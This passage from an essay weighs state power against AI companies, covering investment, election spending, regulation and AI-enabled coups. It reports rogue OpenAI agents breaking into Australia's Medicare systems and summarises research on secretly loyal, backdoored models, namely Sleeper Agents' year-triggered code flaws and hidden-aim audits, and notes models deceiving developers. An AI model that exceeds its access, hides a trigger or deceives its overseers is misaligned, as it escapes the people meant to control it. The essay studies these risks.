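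Kwon's evidence was more worrying than the break-in itself. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. He also said the company had warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about similar incidents. Hobbes's sovereign could punish a corporation for exceeding its limits only if he knew it had done so.

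Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Australia responded with plans for a dedicated regulator, large penalties and a "failure to prevent" offence. Australia has had such an offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The same approach would suit AI agents, because a court would not have to decide what the agent intended or whether anyone had authorised it. But the government does not expect to introduce its AI legislation until 2027, and even then it would need companies to report what their agents had done.

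### Whose money depends on whom?

In the spring of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, by the *Financial Times*' count, much of it in data centres. That is about a seventh as much as the US federal government collected in 2025. The money belongs to the companies and their lenders, so spending it does not directly take anything from the treasury.

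Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world, gave up about $928 million in the 2023 financial year by exempting their equipment from sales tax. The state legislature's auditors estimated that the industry also supported 74,000 jobs there, so Virginia recovered part of this revenue. The federal tax system may matter more in the long run. Chesterman reports an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson that an American company pays only a fifth as much tax when it invests in automating a task as when it hires people for it. If AI takes over more work, the government will have to replace a good deal of revenue, as Kulveit and colleagues also warned.

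A government can also come to rely on the companies' success. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computers and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025. This overstates their contribution, since the United States imported much of the equipment, but a president who wants growth still has a reason to be lenient with the companies making the investment. A government may also want a share of what the companies earn. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, sell more powerful ones to China if the American government received a quarter of the revenue. James I was in much the same position when he tried to regulate the Virginia Company while negotiating for a share of its tobacco.

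In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee the loans that pay for AI chips. She quickly withdrew the suggestion, and the White House's AI adviser ruled out a bailout. A bailout would not necessarily weaken the state. Parliament, for example, gained much of its early control over the East India Company by attaching conditions to the money it lent.

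Dependence on rented computing could be harder to escape. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply more than 60 per cent of the computing power and storage that organisations rent worldwide, and many government departments are among their customers. Six essays by Atal, Utrata and colleagues describe how technology's billionaires gain power through critical infrastructure as well as through political institutions and ideas. A supplier can restrict what part of a foreign army does by withdrawing services. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

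Ukraine relied even more heavily on a foreign supplier after Russia invaded in 2022. According to Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, Ukrainian forces came to need Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Musk's company SpaceX, which left it unclear who decided when they could use it. That September Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. The United States, unlike Ukraine, had authority over SpaceX and could probably have forced it to comply, but did not try. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for Ukraine's service under a contract, which gave governments more say over it.

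### Paying for elections and shaping rules

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 American elections. Much of the money went to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. One, Leading the Future, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee opposes most state regulation of AI, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill and was running for Congress. Meta planned to spend about $65 million on state elections through its own committees.

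Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that supports candidates who favour regulation. This makes it harder for any one company to capture Congress, but AI money now funds both sides, and a candidate who disagrees with both may struggle to be heard.

These sums could change how politicians vote, even though they are small beside the roughly $16 billion that Americans spent on the 2024 federal elections. Few people vote in primaries, so a few million dollars may decide one. A legislator who sees a colleague lose this way may then drop a bill before anyone spends money against her. That kind of influence would leave no payment to investigate, unlike the East India Company's gifts in 1693.

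Companies also influence laws more directly. *The Silicon Valley Effect* argues that the leading AI companies shape regulation, and even treaties, to protect their business, and that scholars underestimate how much. Bores's bill in New York, the RAISE Act, provides some evidence. It originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul, and the version she agreed to in December 2025 reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

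But companies have also lost in Congress. In 2025 several of them wanted it to stop the states from regulating AI, and Republican leaders put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Either the companies had more influence over the president than over the Senate, or he already agreed with them. Outsiders can seldom tell which explanation is right, as with William III's decision to renew the East India Company's charter.

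A company's request for regulation is also weak evidence about capture. OpenAI told the Australian committee that it would welcome compulsory reporting of AI incidents. It may have learned a lesson, or it may prefer a rule it can easily follow to one it can't. A better way to judge a law is to look at what it makes companies do that they weren't already doing.

### What have states done?

In 2025 two American states imposed strict conditions on OpenAI when it needed their approval. It had begun as a charity, and it wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company that could raise money from investors. To do this safely it needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it had incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, not to object. Both of them supervise charities. That October they agreed to the restructuring on several conditions:

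- The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, although it owned only about a quarter of the shares.
- On matters of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the interests of shareholders.
- The foundation's safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model.
- The company must tell the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

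These conditions resemble the kind of charter Hobbes recommended, because they set written limits that public officials can enforce. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely overseeing themselves. And a safety committee that stopped a profitable model might meet the same resistance from staff and investors as the board that dismissed Altman.

The conditions apply to nobody else, since no other leading AI developer is a charity's subsidiary. States have tried other measures for the rest.

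| Measure | What it does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Makes large developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million | Small fines and a narrow definition of an incident |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Requires reports within 72 hours, starting in 2027 | Small fines |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against developers of general models since August 2026 | Lets the European Commission demand information, test models, order their withdrawal and fine companies | Applies only to models on the EU market |
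| Illinois's audit law | Requires audits of AI developers | Depends on what auditors are able to see |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry, confirmed in September 2026 | Investigates Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers | Officials must show that a company broke an existing law |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies promise internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Voluntary, so no court can enforce it |

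The European Commission can impose much larger fines than California can. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore owe €1.5 billion, more than a thousand times California's maximum for a single violation. But if the Commission were too strict, a company could keep its best models out of Europe, and European businesses would lose access to them.

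The break-in in Australia might not have counted as a critical incident under California's law, which mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, but only if the deception makes a catastrophe much more likely. Most incidents that would show a government that an agent is unreliable are less serious than these.

Independent audits could fill this gap. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI chose how much its outside investigators could see. An auditor working under a statute could insist on seeing more, but the White House accord mostly leaves companies to police themselves.

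### Are states still stronger?

Chesterman thinks governments have been too timid. He argues that the people who use AI have an interest in controlling it but lack the leverage, which lies with companies that have no interest in limiting their own profits. International bodies are not much help. The first UN General Assembly resolution on AI, in March 2024, only "encourages" companies to comply with laws that apply to them. He suggests that governments should consider breaking up technology companies if they are too big to regulate.

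He adds that only China has managed to do this, and gives the example of Alibaba, which split into six units in 2023. The example is weaker than it looks, because all six stayed under one parent company, which soon abandoned its plans to sell shares in the cloud and logistics units separately. China has had more success frightening companies than splitting them up. In November 2020 its regulators stopped the sale of shares in Alibaba's sister company Ant two days before trading was due to start, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, disappeared from public view for almost three months.

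The other remedy Chesterman discusses is nationalisation, which is how Britain finally dealt with the East India Company. He thinks today's technology giants arguably have more cultural and political influence than the company did, though they have no army. He also repeats a claim that the company controlled half the world's trade. This cannot be right, since even Britain traded far more with Europe and the Americas than with Asia.

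The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) that states would remain much more powerful than technology companies. He was answering Ian Bremmer, who thought that these companies had begun to rival states. In 2023 Bremmer developed the idea with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, describing a "technopolar" world in which power comes from control of computing, algorithms and data. Walt has the stronger argument about the companies' home governments. A state controls the land that data centres stand on, regulates the grid that powers them and runs the courts that their owners depend on. Anthropic, for example, hired lawyers when Hegseth threatened its business.

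The argument is much less convincing for other states. Australia learned about the break-in from OpenAI, and Ukraine had to ask Musk for coverage. Neither could have searched the headquarters of the company involved or replaced its directors. They could ban its services, but that would also hurt the people who relied on them. An AI company could therefore be too strong for most governments but still weaker than its home government.

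### Coups with fewer people

A state is stronger than a company only as long as its soldiers and officials obey it. They can also refuse an unlawful order. On 3 December 2024 the president of South Korea, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many were slow or reluctant to act, and 190 legislators got into the chamber and voted to end martial law less than three hours after he announced it.

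Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). He is worried about people using AI to seize power, not about AI seizing it for itself. Today, anyone who wants to seize a country needs thousands of others to fight, keep order and run the ministries. If AI systems could do this work, a few people might be enough. The paper describes three ways a small group could get control of these systems.

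A head of state could have AI systems built to be openly loyal to him. If an army replaced most of its troops with drones that obeyed their commander in everything, the commander could send them against parliament without having to persuade anyone.

The loyalty could also be secret. Suppose the head of an AI company trains a model to behave normally until he gives it a signal, and then to serve him. The army tests the model, finds nothing wrong and installs it in its weapons. If he then gave the signal, the company would control the army's weapons without having raised an army of its own.

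The third way is to withhold the best systems from others. If a company's most capable model could plan, hack and persuade far better than anyone else's, a few insiders might use it against rivals who did not know it existed. If the model also helped build its successor, the company's lead could grow quickly.

Davidson and colleagues propose several safeguards. Developers should train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. Military systems should obey the law and answer to several people. Outside experts should check models for secret loyalties, and companies should share their most powerful capabilities with more than one body, so that no small group has sole use of them.

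Checking for secret loyalties is difficult. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour from the largest models. Samuel Marks and colleagues later had more encouraging results when they put a hidden aim into a model and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model itself and its training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Laws that require audits may therefore do little against secret loyalties unless they also let auditors examine models and their training data.

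Training military systems to refuse unlawful orders raises the question of who decides which orders they will refuse, the issue that divided Anthropic and the Pentagon. If the company decides, a private body is setting limits on the army, but if the defence secretary decides, he can remove the limits that would stop him. A legislature could write the rules and have people from outside both the company and the ministry check that the systems follow them. Hobbes would have objected to this arrangement because it deliberately divides command of the militia.

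Chesterman's remedies include nationalising the leading AI company and breaking it up. Nationalising it would end the danger from its directors, but it would give a president who wanted to stay in office sole control of the best systems. Breaking it up would make sole control less likely, though several competing companies might take more risks to get ahead. Hobbes's advice to strengthen the sovereign against corporations therefore works only if other people can still stop the sovereign.

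It is doubtful that such a coup could happen soon, because armies still need people to carry supplies, repair equipment and hold streets, and they are slow to adopt new weapons. Millions of citizens could also strike or block roads. But the plotters would need to automate only some of the work. A president with only a few thousand reliable soldiers might fail today and succeed with the same soldiers once AI systems could watch the population and run the ministries.

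The plotters would also be taking a risk. They would have to trust the AI systems with weapons and government after removing most of the people who could notice if the systems began to pursue other aims. If that happened, the plotters could no longer ask the old army for help.
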